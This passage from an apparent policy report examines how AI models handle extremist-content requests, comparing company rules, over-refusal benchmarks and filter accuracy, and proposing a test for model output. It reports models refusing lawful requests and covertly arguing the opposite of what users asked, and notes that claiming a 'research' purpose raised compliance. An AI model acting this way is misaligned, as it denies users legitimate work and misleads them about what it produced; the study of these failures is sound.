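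The October report found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups had used the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. This need not conflict with the count of 30 cases, since many of those may involve individuals acting alone. The finding suggests that the danger from stripped models is still mostly potential. However, police may have trouble noticing these models, because a model run on someone's own computer leaves no account or records with a company.

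Sceptics argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they do, and that many predictions rest on worst cases. They also note that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, simple and familiar tools. *Guardrails Under Test* accepts most of this but replies that a model stripped of its guardrails is such a tool. It adds that prosecutions lag behind events by months or years, so today's cases reflect earlier habits.

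The reply is convincing about cost and availability, but less so about familiarity, since setting up a private model still takes more effort than opening an ordinary chatbot. Baele (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, is wary of both alarm and optimism, which he thinks depend on the same simplistic story of an AI revolution. He expects AI to strengthen extremists and strong states at the same time. For propaganda, the sceptics' word "efficient" seems about right. The Buffalo attacker largely copied his reasons for killing from other people, so a chatbot would mainly have saved him time.

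### Changed minds and violence

The best evidence that model-written propaganda can persuade people comes from research on ordinary politics. Jose and colleagues cite an experiment, published by Goldstein and others in 2024, in which 43.5% of participants agreed with a claim after reading propaganda written by GPT-3, compared with 24.4% of a control group. They also cite research in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents, and a study that found model-written arguments about as convincing as human-written ones.

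A difference of 19 percentage points is large, especially for a model as old as GPT-3. But participants risk nothing by agreeing with a political claim, and it is much harder to move someone from agreeing with a claim to approving of murder. The results also don't show how long the change lasts after participants close the page and talk to their friends.

The participants may also be the wrong people to test, because censors worry about a susceptible minority rather than most adults. Researchers could find that a text had no effect on the average reader even if it had a terrible effect on one in ten thousand.

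XGUARD and Tech Against Terrorism measure what models will write, the expert survey measures whether the text looks genuine, and the persuasion experiments measure opinions. None of these studies measures whether text written by a model leads to violence.

Researchers probably can't test that prediction directly. Showing people a text to find out whether it makes them kill would be indefensible, and the experiment would probably fail anyway because attacks are so rare. If a manifesto led one reader in 100,000 to attack someone, there would be about a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 readers in an experiment would attack anyone, and the manifesto would look harmless.

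Researchers must rely on the histories of real attackers, which have the same weakness as the evidence on the Christchurch manifesto. Chat records can reveal more than a file on an attacker's computer because they show what he asked for, what he received and how his requests changed. But even a complete record of the Finnish teenager's conversations could not show whether he would have attacked the girls if the chatbot had refused to work on his manifesto.

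## Company rules, automatic filters and refusals of lawful requests

The researchers who ran the tests in the last section chose their own standards for what counts as extremist. AI companies also set standards, which they enforce by training models to decline some requests, running automatic filters that can block a request or an answer, and suspending users who break the rules. A user who gets no answer often can't tell whether the model or a filter was responsible.

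### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is a public document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave. Under the October 2025 version, a model must not create content that "praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence". It can discuss those agendas critically or factually, for example in news reporting, historical analysis or education. OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concern other subjects, such as conversations with teenagers.

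The October 2025 version illustrates the rule with four requests.

| Request | Acceptable answer | Unacceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about Islamic State | A factual account of its origins and attacks | None given |
| A pamphlet persuading young people to join it | A refusal, with an outline of how such pamphlets work and how communities can resist them | A sentence of disapproval, followed by the pamphlet |
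| An example of propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, with an explanation of the harm | One short quotation, labelled as propaganda, and an explanation of how it dehumanises people | The same quotation with only a date and a remark that the slogan was common |
| A reaction from someone thinking of joining Islamic State | Facts about its crimes, a warning about the law and a suggestion to talk to someone they trust | A description of the stages by which people join |

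OpenAI treats a disclaimer before a pamphlet much as New Zealand's censors treated the one in Breivik's manifesto. OpenAI's example about quotation is stricter than New Zealand law. A historian might want a list of ten slogans, with their dates, to analyze in a lecture. The list would almost certainly be lawful there, but the model would apparently have to add criticism that the historian doesn't need.

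The approved reply to the possible recruit is the weakest of the four. It ignores the user's remark that the group claims to defend traditions. OpenAI wants its models to discourage such users without moralising or lecturing, and asking the user which traditions they had in mind would probably do that better than listing crimes.

The rule on extremism has OpenAI's highest level of authority, so neither users nor businesses that build products on the model can switch it off. The rule has no exception for good causes, so a model should not supply new forbidden material even for research that seems legitimate.

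OpenAI allows more when the user provides the text. A model should carry out "limited requests" to translate, summarise, classify or correct sensitive material that the user has pasted in, even if it would have declined to write that material itself. It must not fill in missing parts or retrieve a text from its title, a restriction that addresses attempts to reassemble a manifesto from extracts. OpenAI reasons that the extra risk is minimal because the user already has the text, and that other tools could do the same work.

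That reasoning fits a moderator who wants to know what a post in Arabic means, but not someone who pastes in a whole manifesto and asks for it in Portuguese, because the translation makes it readable to new people. The word "limited" may be meant for such cases, but OpenAI doesn't define it, and the exception doesn't override the company's other policies.

A user's stated intentions can also change the answer. In another of OpenAI's examples, a model gives the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre when the question is neutral, but declines when the user says they want to work out how much explosive to buy. The formula is in school textbooks, so refusing doesn't keep it from the user. OpenAI's reason is that helping would implicitly endorse the plan. Models are not supposed to question users about their intentions before deciding whether to refuse. This is sensible, because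 anyone planning an attack could lie.

In February 2025 OpenAI said it had reinforced the principle that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion unless the model is causing significant harm. In March 2026 it added that the Model Spec is partly a target, not a claim that its models already follow it perfectly. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could manipulate people or help create highly effective propaganda campaigns.

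### Anthropic's policy for users

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars the people and businesses that use its Claude models from inciting, facilitating or promoting violent extremism or terrorism, giving material support to organisations or people associated with it, or glorifying graphic violence. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) introduced the current version, which took effect on 12 November and mostly clarifies existing rules.

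This part of Anthropic's policy forbids users to promote "any act of violence" against people, animals or property. Taken literally, that would cover an advertisement for possum traps. Anthropic gives no examples here of permitted and forbidden texts and lists no exceptions for history, news or art. The rule's scope depends largely on the meaning of "promote", as in New Zealand law, but there is no equivalent of the *Moonen* judgment to explain the word.

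Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of The Future of Free Speech, quoted an earlier version of the policy that also forbade users to "depict support for" terrorist organisations. A novelist could have broken that rule with one sympathetic terrorist character. The current wording is better because it refers to material support, which suggests practical help rather than a scene in a book.

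Anthropic's new section on deceptive campaigns also forbids networks of fake accounts and fake news sites, whatever their message. It would cover the user who wants two hundred versions of a warning about a minority if fake accounts were going to post them. Another rule forbids using Claude to "analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization". Content moderation is allowed, but on a plain reading New Zealand's Classification Office could not use Claude to examine a suspected manifesto. The Office might be able to negotiate an exception, because Anthropic can agree to different terms with some government customers.

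The update helped reporters slightly. Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the company had removed journalism from its list of high-risk uses, which carry extra requirements such as review by a qualified person.

Anthropic addresses the model itself in a separate document, the constitution it published in January 2026. It asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the best response for all of them together. Claude may have to refuse everyone if one sender in a million could use the answer to kill many people, but it may answer a request that many people send with bad intentions if most senders could do only trivial harm. The few absolute prohibitions cover matters such as weapons capable of mass casualties, so Claude has to use judgement when someone requests propaganda. Anthropic also tells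 Claude not to assume that an unhelpful answer is safe.

### Wider than a ban

Both companies forbid more than the laws do. OpenAI's rule forbids text that praises a violent extremist agenda, whether or not it is likely to influence anyone. New Zealand, the UK and Australia all require some link between the praise and what a reader might do, although the Australian test is easy to meet. OpenAI's rule also doesn't define "extremist", so a user who wanted a tribute to Nelson Mandela's early support for sabotage would depend on the model using the word as most people do.

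Company rules differ most from the law on opinions. OpenAI forbids content that demeans or dehumanises people because of their race, religion or sexuality, and Anthropic forbids conspiracy stories meant to target a group. An essay arguing that politicians are secretly replacing white Europeans, with no mention of violence, is lawful in New Zealand under *Living Word*, but a user who asked Claude to write it would probably break Anthropic's policy.

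Company rules also allow fewer exceptions than the law does for people with good reasons. A scholar can apply to the Classification Office for an exemption, and a defendant in the UK can show a reasonable excuse. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should refuse a moderator who wants fifty invented recruitment posts to test a filter, however good the reason.

A company's rules can also prohibit less than a country's law does. For example, translating a pasted copy of a banned manifesto could be a crime in New Zealand even if a model's rules allow it under the exception for pasted text. OpenAI acknowledges in its usage policies that its rules do not replace legal requirements.

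Companies have some justification for refusing lawful requests, since a refusal doesn't subject the user to prosecution. Newspapers are likewise free to reject racist articles that would be legal to print. But a newspaper chooses what to publish under its own name, while hundreds of millions of people use chatbots to write under their own names. If a few companies all refuse the same requests, users with lawful but unpopular opinions can't easily find an alternative.

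That is a reason to want clear rules, but Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found few when they reviewed the policies of eight companies in mid-2025. They judged the policies against the protection of free expression in the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*. For hate speech, they asked whether each company named the protected groups, explained the harm it wanted to prevent, specified the kinds of speech it restricted and exempted users such as journalists.

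None of the seven companies with a hate speech policy met all four requirements, and xAI, which makes Grok, had no such policy. Only Mistral AI, a French company, had a closed list of protected groups. Google reserved the right to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, but Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues thought this too vague to count. As the researchers acknowledge, the covenant binds states, not companies, so these results are criticisms rather than findings that anyone broke the law.

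### How often models refuse lawful requests

By 2025, developers had begun to measure over-refusal, which is a model's refusal of lawful, harmless requests. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely than its predecessor to answer an ambiguous request with general information instead of refusing. OpenAI began training models to give a safe partial answer where possible instead of refusing outright. Like the *Moonen* test, this approach is based on the text, not on motives.

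None of these results is specifically about extremism. The companies also chose the questions and marked the answers, so outside tests are a useful check. In August and September 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues sent 64 lawful but controversial requests to each of eight models. They asked for the arguments behind a position in 24 requests and for a Facebook post supporting one in the other 40. The subjects included reparations for slavery, transgender athletes, the war in Ukraine and the origin of COVID-19. The team counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined or contradicted the request, but not if it complied and added counterarguments.

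| Model | Arguments supplied | Facebook posts written | All requests accepted | Company's 2024 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | Not tested |
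| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75% | 40% | 53% | Not tested |

The last column comes from a smaller exercise in February 2024, so it shows the direction of change better than how much changed. In 2024 Anthropic's model wrote none of the Facebook posts. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 23 of the 40 and declined the other 17, which were on subjects that politicians argue about on television. Only the two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, refused to supply arguments, and they refused only on subjects sensitive in China, such as Taiwan or the Tiananmen massacre.

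Models generally explained the case for an opinion more readily than they wrote a post arguing for it. That caution makes sense for a text that promotes violence, but it makes very little sense for a post about women's sport, because the opinion is lawful in either form. The models may have learned to treat advocacy itself as a warning sign, even though its legality in most of these countries depends on what someone advocates.

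Grok's perfect score came a few weeks after it gave antisemitic answers on X. Because the test contained only lawful requests, it can't distinguish a model with good judgement from one with no limits. Tech Against Terrorism's pilot has the reverse problem. The study is also limited because the researchers chose the subjects themselves, sent each request once, in English, and didn't continue the conversation. None of the published examples of subjects involves praise for terrorism, so the results don't show how often a model refuses a student's question about the Christchurch attacks.

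Benchmarks that include both harmful and harmless requests are more informative. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, has 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and 200 unsafe ones. The strictest version of Llama 2 they tested fully refused 38% of the harmless questions. OR-Bench, a much larger benchmark from 2024, found the same problem across many models. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. The models in both studies are old, but this pattern is a reason to distrust any safety score reported without an over-refusal rate.

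A model can refuse a request without saying so, by arguing the opposite position. In a companion chapter to the study by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University turned news headlines into questions of opinion on 19 issues. They asked a GPT model and a DeepSeek model to answer each question both yes and no, then to write social media posts on each side. The models never declined. But when asked for a post arguing no, each model argued yes 22% of the time. When asked for a post arguing yes, the GPT model argued no 11% of the time and the DeepSeek model 13%.

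A count of refusals alone would have missed these reversals, which Greene and Shapiro blame on the companies' design choices. Some may be mistakes, either by the models or by the program that judged which side each post took. But the rates varied by subject, which suggests that mistakes don't explain all of them. The GPT model resisted arguing against free speech, and DeepSeek resisted claiming that China destabilises the Middle East.

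### Why filters confuse reporting with propaganda

A filter that blocks extremist text needs a definition of extremism, and the definition affects what the filter finds. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, tested three definitions on a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, a public collection of about three trillion words and word fragments that developers use to train language models. They used four models to classify each document as extremist or not.

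The three definitions emphasise different things:

- **The UK government's:** promoting an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's rights or undermine liberal democracy, or to make it easier for others to do so.
- **J.M. Berger's:** the belief that one's own group can never succeed or survive without hostile action against another, which can range from verbal attacks to genocide.
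- **Alex Schmid's:** a list of traits that moderate politics rejects, such as being intolerant, authoritarian and willing to use any means, including violence.

Another model, GPT-4o mini, rechecked every document the four had flagged. The numbers in brackets in the table show how many of these documents it also classified as extremist.

| Model | Berger | Schmid | UK government |
|---|---|---|---|
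| Llama 3.3 | 1,356 (286) | 1,058 (241) | 587 (225) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 373 (189) | 680 (233) | 519 (221) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 367 (208) | 329 (193) | 315 (195) |
| Gemma 4 | 301 (176) | 205 (157) | 195 (150) |

With Berger's definition, Llama flagged more than four times as many documents as Gemma. It also flagged more documents under that definition alone than when asked whether a document met any of the three definitions, which is logically inconsistent. The recheck removed most of Llama's results and made the two models' results more similar, but their agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

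Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, therefore read 30 of the documents that both Gemma and GPT-4o mini had flagged, ten for each definition. Ten contained extremist narratives, nine of them right-wing and one left-wing. Six were hate speech without an extremist narrative, and four were news articles about extremists or terrorism. Four were violent or highly partisan without being extremist, and four were political discussions from outside Europe and North America that she could not judge without local knowledge. One tried to make extreme ideas seem normal. The last was harmless and argued against extremism and polarisation.

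So two automatic checks in a row had failed to separate reporters and critics from the people they were writing about. Some of the other results follow from the definitions, none of which requires a text to encourage violence. Only two of the 30 documents openly called for violence. A filter that blocked all 30 would have blocked many texts that a New Zealand censor would have had no grounds to ban.

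Missing context explains more of the errors. The researchers told the models to ignore each document's source and author, as a filter often must. Some of the extremist or hateful text in the sample came from an investigative archive of leaked chats from extremist communities. The archive publishes the extremists' own words to expose them to scrutiny. The EU's regulation would protect it because of that purpose, which a program reading one page at a time could not detect.

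The sample of 30 is small, so the proportions are rough. Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that about one document in 2,000 contains extremist narratives or hate speech, which would be about 2.5 million in the whole collection. They conclude that even if they overcounted tenfold, the collection contains hundreds of thousands. They didn't recheck the documents that the models hadn't flagged, so the true number may be higher.

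A filter's warnings are much less reliable when the documents it is meant to catch are rare. A very good filter might catch 95% of those documents and wrongly flag only 1% of the rest. In a sample of 200,000 that contained 100 of them, it would catch 95 and wrongly flag almost 2,000 others, so about 95% of its warnings would be false. The proportion of extremist requests to a chatbot may be higher or lower than one in 2,000, but the same arithmetic applies to anything rare.

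The expert's sample included no jihadist propaganda and only one news story about jihadist terrorism. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that websites remove jihadist propaganda more thoroughly because governments list the groups responsible. If so, a developer who tested a filter on this sample would learn a lot about right-wing text and almost nothing about Islamist text. Participants in the Classification Office's workshops had worried about uneven treatment of the two, and a filter could cause it without anyone intending it.

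Nikolaev and Mattheis leave open whether developers should remove extremist text from training data or keep it with suitable context. They argue that free speech is not a primary concern here, because training a model on a text is different from letting someone post it. That is true for the people who wrote the texts, but users also have an interest in what the model learns. A filter this inaccurate would remove news reports along with the propaganda, leaving the model less able to answer a historian's questions about terrorism.

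### The cost of each mistake

When a model wrongly refuses a historian's request, the historian usually loses time, but can turn to libraries and colleagues and will probably rephrase the question. A reporter with an hour to explain a new manifesto has less time for these alternatives, and may publish a worse account or turn to a model with fewer safeguards. In both cases the harm is modest but frequent, and nobody keeps track of it.

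Moderators suffer more from an inaccurate filter because almost everything they handle looks dangerous. If a model won't discuss a post containing a coded threat, they lose help where they most need it. A wrong answer can also lead them to leave propaganda online or delete a survivor's account of an attack. OpenAI's exception for pasted text is therefore valuable to them.

People leaving extremist groups may have the most to lose from refusals of lawful requests. They might still use the group's slang, half believe its claims and want help answering a former friend who is trying to win them back. Their request would resemble one from a committed member, so a filter might block it. Recruiters often say that outsiders will never listen, and a refusal would seem to confirm it. How often this happens is unknown, because the tests of lawful requests used single questions on public controversies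 rather than long, confused conversations about a person's own beliefs.

The harm from wrongly allowing a text varies far more. Working bomb instructions can kill people, and the company can't take them back once a user has them. A flattering profile of an attacker is also a mistake, but it would need receptive readers before it did any harm, and a slightly too sympathetic summary would probably do none. A filter can therefore reasonably be strict about instructions, even if it wrongly refuses some chemists, and much more lenient about ideas. A single threshold for everything labelled "extremism" would be too loose for instructions and too strict for ideas.

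Companies can also reduce the harm from mistakes they can't avoid. Anthropic tells users that being blocked does not by itself mean they have broken the rules, which matters to researchers who remember what happened to Rizwaan Sabir. It also lets people who work in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for access with adjusted safeguards. The policy lists no such programme for people who study extremism. A programme modelled on New Zealand's exemptions would help historians, reporters and moderators, but not a 19-year-old trying to leave a neo-Nazi group, who won't apply for access before using the model.

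## A test for model output, applied to hard requests

A model whose company is strict about instructions and lenient about ideas still has to decide how to handle each request. The following test is an inference from New Zealand's rulings, terrorism law and the research on dangerous speech. No court, censor or company has adopted it, and a reader could accept all that evidence and still draw the line elsewhere.

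### Why the text should stand alone

Bans on terrorist texts depend on how a text treats violence, not on its subject or the material it includes. The Christchurch manifesto reprints poems by Dylan Thomas and William Ernest Henley, and the Classification Office mentioned both in its ruling. Teachers can still assign those poems, and politicians can still argue about birth rates and immigration. The Office banned the manifesto because its author used such material to justify murder and call for more.

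A text that is acceptable only because of a disclaimer or fictional setting stops being acceptable when someone deletes it. Anyone can do this, since a disclaimer is usually one sentence at the top and a fictional setting may be only a line saying that a character wrote what follows. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) classes a recruitment pamphlet as disallowed "even with a disclaimer", and the Classification Office warns that fictional content can be illegal too.

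A model also knows much more about the text it writes than about the person who asked for it.

These points suggest that a model should consider how its output would function if a stranger found it on a forum, without the request, the user's explanation or the model's warnings. If it would work there as propaganda for violence or as a manual, the model should not write it in that form, whoever is asking.

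This needs a limit, because a determined editor can turn almost anything into propaganda, as someone did with the Pakistani charity's film about child abduction. A model that guarded against every possible edit couldn't write anything about terrorism. It is more reasonable for the model to consider whether someone could copy one continuous passage and post it as propaganda without rewriting it. A history essay with a few quoted sentences passes this test, but an essay with two pages of newly invented propaganda fails, even if the other ten pages are excellent.

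The user's purpose still matters, but mainly when it is bad. Someone who says they are planning an attack should get no help with it, even if the answer would be harmless by itself. A good purpose can't make a dangerous text safe, because other people could use the same text for harm. A stated bad purpose also deserves more weight than a good one because people rarely invent bad purposes.

### Five questions about the text

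**Does it urge readers to act?** A text urges violence if readers would conclude from it that they, or people like them, should hurt someone. It can do this through direct orders. Most pages in the strategy section of the Christchurch manifesto end with one in capital letters. It can also do this without giving an order, for example by presenting a killer as someone to follow. A furious call to vote, march or strike is not a problem.

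**Does it speak for the movement?** A text speaks for a movement when it calls immigrants invaders itself, rather than reporting that a group calls them that. Social media companies already treat a movement's own voice as a special case. Saltman and Gilmour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, write for the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body with more than 30 member platforms. They note that anything a known terrorist network produces would break the members' policies, even if it isn't violent. A model is not a terrorist network, but people may mistake its imitation of such material for the real thing, as experts on Islamic State did.

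**Does the output name targets or methods?** A list of places that terrorists have attacked is a historical record, but a list of places they could attack next suggests targets, even if every address is in the phone book. A description of a method crosses the line if a reader could follow it and get a working result.

**Is it shaped for a susceptible audience?** One sign is a post that uses a white supremacist joke without explaining it, which shows sympathisers that the writer is one of them. A guide for teachers would explain what the joke means. Another sign is text that flatters lonely readers or promises them a purpose, if that purpose is violence.

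**Is it ready to distribute?** Text that comes with a title, a slogan, hashtags and a dozen variations saves a propagandist work. A propagandist would have to write up rough notes on the same argument before using them.

Working instructions for an attack or a call to kill are each enough for a refusal. The movement's voice, a receptive audience and a finished format are not enough, even together, since an ordinary election leaflet has all three. They matter when the text also justifies violence or invents a threat from a minority, because they make the text more likely to reach someone who will act on it. In a marginal case, the model should usually answer but change whatever causes the problem, for example by adding attribution or writing an explanation instead of a leaflet.

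### Novels need villains

Novelists have good reason to worry about this test. A terrorist in a novel speaks for his movement, chooses listeners who are most likely to agree, and urges them to act. A writer who removes all of that makes the character dull.

Models already seem to be poor at playing villains. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had models play 800 fictional characters, divided equally among four moral levels. Another model scored how well each performance fitted the character, starting from five points, deducting points for each lapse and adding a small bonus for longer dialogue.

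| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

The models had particular trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression. The researchers blame safety training, because heavily safety-trained models did especially badly. That is plausible, but the models may also have seen fewer good examples, since villains made up only 2.6% of the characters in the collection the researchers sampled.

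The largest drop, 0.43 points, was between flawed-but-good characters and egoists. Villains scored only 0.09 points lower than egoists. A scene in which an egoist lies to his brother about a will doesn't promote terrorism, so a narrow rule against free-standing propaganda probably isn't the main reason for these results. If anything, the study supports replacing a general squeamishness about bad people with a narrower rule.

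The test allows a frightening villain. In a scene, he speaks to particular people, and the reader sees the effect on them. He can be charming and clever, notice that a boy has no friends, and lie to him so well that the boy thanks him. Most of the menace comes from the boy's reactions and from what the reader knows about the lies. Such a passage would work poorly as a leaflet, unlike a speech of four unbroken pages against a real minority, which would read the same without the character's name.

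Some serious novelists will still want the four pages and will have to write them without the model's help. That is a real loss, but *The Turner Diaries* shows that a novel can carry propaganda, and fiction is an obvious excuse for requesting it. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) relays a magazine's claim that the attacker got violent material from ChatGPT in the form of fiction. The magazine did not describe its sources, so the claim may be wrong.

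### Filters need examples

A developer training a filter to recognise recruitment posts needs examples, and one who has too few may ask a model to invent some. The purpose is good, and refusing does some harm, because a worse filter lets more propaganda through. But if the model writes five hundred recruitment posts to train the filter, those posts could also be used to recruit people.

The developer can often get real extremist material. Tech Against Terrorism's *Terrorist Content Analytics Platform* includes an archive of verified terrorist media for platforms and researchers. Real material is also better for training a filter, because one trained on model-written examples may learn the model's style instead of the extremists'. Saltman and Gilmour recommend continuous data collection under expert supervision when companies train such tools. An archive only partly meets the need, though,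 since slang changes quickly and a small developer may struggle to get access.

A model can still help build a filter by labeling posts that the developer pastes in, explaining coded terms and looking for gaps in the data. It can also write harmless training examples, such as news reports about attacks, angry but lawful political posts and survivors' accounts. These examples are important because filters wrongly flag reporters and critics, among others.

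The one remaining case where invented propaganda is hard to replace is building a filter to detect propaganda written by AI. That work needs an agreement with the company that runs the model, not just a claim in the request to be a filter developer, so that someone knows who has the output and what will happen to it.

### Laws differ by country

The same tract can be lawful in Ohio and criminal in England, and a model often has no information about where its user is. Companies don't offer a common definition of extremism either. Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic both mention extremism in the safety documents they publish with their models but don't define it there. Saltman and Gilmour want more research on how differing definitions affect AI safety.

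The free-standing-text test does not predict what a court would decide. A manifesto that names people to kill is about as dangerous in one country as in another, even if only one of them would prosecute its author. So a model that follows the test will sometimes decline to write a text that an American could lawfully publish. That is tolerable because the American can still write and publish the text without the model.

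Countries that ban too much pose a harder problem. Some governments call peaceful separatists terrorists, and someone who writes an essay arguing for independence could go to prison. If a model applied the strictest law it knew of to everyone, those governments would decide what people elsewhere could write. The model should help with the essay, because the essay doesn't call for violence, and should warn a user who mentions living under such a law about the legal risk. A company may have to obey orders in such a country, but it should not treat them as evidence that the essay promotes violence.

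### A new text has no attack behind it

The Christchurch ruling gives this test only limited support, because the Classification Office relied heavily on the manifesto's link to the killings, which a new text from a chatbot would lack. The test is stricter than the ruling on this point, so it needs its own justification.

Part of the justification is that a model may see a manifesto months before an attack, whereas a censor usually sees it afterward, when its importance is obvious. AFP's *Student stabs three girls in Finland* (2025) reports that a teenager sent his manifesto to several media outlets before stabbing three girls at his school. While he was working on it, the text had no link to any violence.

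The words alone can be enough in such a case. GNET quotes the purported manifesto as calling girls "easier targets" and describing the idea of hurting them as pleasant. Without predicting the stabbings, a model could recognize that this text named a group to attack and presented the attack as desirable.

Most people who ask for manifestos are probably curious, testing the model or trying to shock someone, rather than preparing an attack.

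The better argument for declining is that a curious user still gets an explanation of how manifestos work, and loses only a document that very few people have a good use for. If the model writes the document, perhaps no one will ever read it, but someone might post it beside a livestream. Even a small chance of that seems to outweigh the user's loss. The same reasoning would not justify refusing the explanation, which many people need.

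### Eleven requests

The table applies the test to requests that a model might receive without any other warning signs in the conversation.

| Request | Verdict | Reason | What the model can offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-page summary of the Christchurch manifesto | Answer | It reports the attacker's claims and urges nothing | Attributed claims, without his targets or methods |
| An analysis of why its rhetoric appeals to some young men | Answer | It explains the techniques instead of using them | Short quotations, each with an explanation |
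| The strongest case for a region's independence, without violence | Answer | It urges only lawful politics | The whole argument, as forceful as the user likes |
| A terrorist leader's speech in a novel | Answer, as a scene | Its effect depends on the people listening | A persuasive speaker, with listeners who doubt him or fall for him |
| The same leader's complete manifesto, as an appendix to the novel | Decline the full text | Someone could post the appendix unchanged | A chapter in which another character finds and reads it |
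| A complete new manifesto "for research" | Decline | The purpose disappears when someone copies the text | An analysis of real manifestos |
| Five hundred recruitment posts to train a filter | Decline the posts | They are ready to distribute | Labels for real posts, and harmless examples |
| A polish of the user's own draft, which calls for attacks | Decline | Better prose would make the call more effective | Help with the grievance, once the call has gone |
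| A translation of a threatening post for a moderator | Answer | It is short, and the moderator needs to understand it | A literal translation, with notes on slang and doubtful words |
| A song in honour of a bomber | Depends on the song | Mourning or history differs from a call to follow him | A song about his life or the people he left behind |
| A reply to a friend who is joining a violent group | Answer | It argues against violence | Help to write the reply in the user's own words |

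Arguments for independence are easy to separate from violence, but other grievances are harder. If a user asks for the strongest case that immigration is too high, the model should write it without apologising in every paragraph. A case that consists of an invented plot by immigrants to exterminate everyone else is different, because readers who believed it would probably conclude that violence was justified, even if the text never mentioned violence.

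One of OpenAI's examples separates a grievance from a remedy quite well. A user asks for reasons to put Christians in camps. The approved answer declines but offers to discuss concerns about religion's role in public life in a way that respects people's rights. A user who is angry about a church's political influence can still get a strong essay about it.

An extremist manifesto written by a model is less useful for research than it sounds. A historian needs to know what extremists wrote, and an invented text is not evidence of that. A psychologist who studies persuasion can often use milder claims from ordinary politics. A safety tester wants to know whether the model will comply, so a refusal is a usable result.

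A researcher might want a sample manifesto to show students, but they would learn more from the Classification Office's ruling because it explains each tactic. The word "research" may also have too much influence on a model's response. Models were more compliant in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot when research was the stated purpose, and the organisation recommends that developers test for this before release.

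When a user asks a model to edit their own draft, the test is stricter than OpenAI's exception for pasted text, which includes "improving the grammar". Correcting the spelling adds little, but a model that turns a confused rant into a clear and moving one has added clarity and emotional force. OpenAI forbids the model to add new disallowed content or refine dangerous details, but a model can make a call to kill better organised without doing either.

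A moderator who pastes in a manifesto wants to remove it, while someone who has written one probably wants people to read it. The model should tell the writer plainly that it won't improve a call for attacks, then show concern for them, for example by asking what happened and suggesting someone to talk to. If the draft mentions a date or a place, the model should treat the situation as urgent. Most angry drafts don't call for attacks. If one sentence in a complaint to the council reads as a threat, the model can edit the rest and explain how the recipient is likely to take that sentence.

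A model can write a ballad about a rebel who died in 1798, even if he blew up a bridge. A song about someone who bombed a station last month is harder, but his mother might want one for the funeral, and mourning him doesn't encourage anyone to copy him. The model should decline to write a chorus that promises listeners the same glory. In cases between these, it can ask what the song is for, though the words will usually make that clear.

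Mistakes in translation can hurt innocent people. CREST describes how Facebook's system mistranslated "good morning" in Arabic as "attack them", after which Israeli authorities arrested the Palestinian who had posted it. A model's translation should therefore include a note when a word has several meanings, especially if one of them is a threat. Refusing to translate would leave a moderator to guess what the post means.

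**The reply to a friend.** The evidence for this answer is limited. CREST reviews research on counter-speech written by models. In one study, verbal aggression fell on two Reddit forums after a bot, disguised as a man, began replying to aggressive users. In a later study on X, replies written by a model reduced hate less than replies written by people, and users who saw the model's replies posted more hate afterwards. The researchers suspected that users had recognised the machine's style.

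Those studies concerned strangers, so their findings may not apply much to friends. They are still a reason for the model to ask what the two friends have in common and help the user write, instead of producing a finished sermon. The user may know details that are more useful than anything a model could supply, such as that the friend joined because of a girlfriend.

### Refusing the whole subject

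A company could avoid all of these judgements by making its model refuse to discuss terrorism. The rule would be simple and hard for users to argue with. It might be sensible for a product with a narrow purpose, such as a homework helper for small children.

The rule would be a bad trade-off for a general chatbot. The chatbot would have to refuse the historian, the moderator and the worried friend, none of whom wants propaganda. It also couldn't offer the alternatives that OpenAI recommends when someone asks for a recruitment pamphlet, such as signs that a recruiter is targeting someone and programmes that help young people find a community.

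The rule would not even stop the most dangerous texts. It would let through the false warning about the refugee hostel, which doesn't mention terrorism, and block a lecture on how such rumours lead to violence.

### Treating the model as a neutral tool

The opposite approach is to treat a model like a word processor and leave responsibility to its users. Flora's *There is no AI loophole* (2026) compares AI tools to pens, which might seem to support this. If users already face prison for making or sharing a banned text, a company could argue that it doesn't need to judge their requests.

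That argument has force for opinions, since nobody elected the companies. A user who wants a harsh, unfair and lawful attack on the government should get one.

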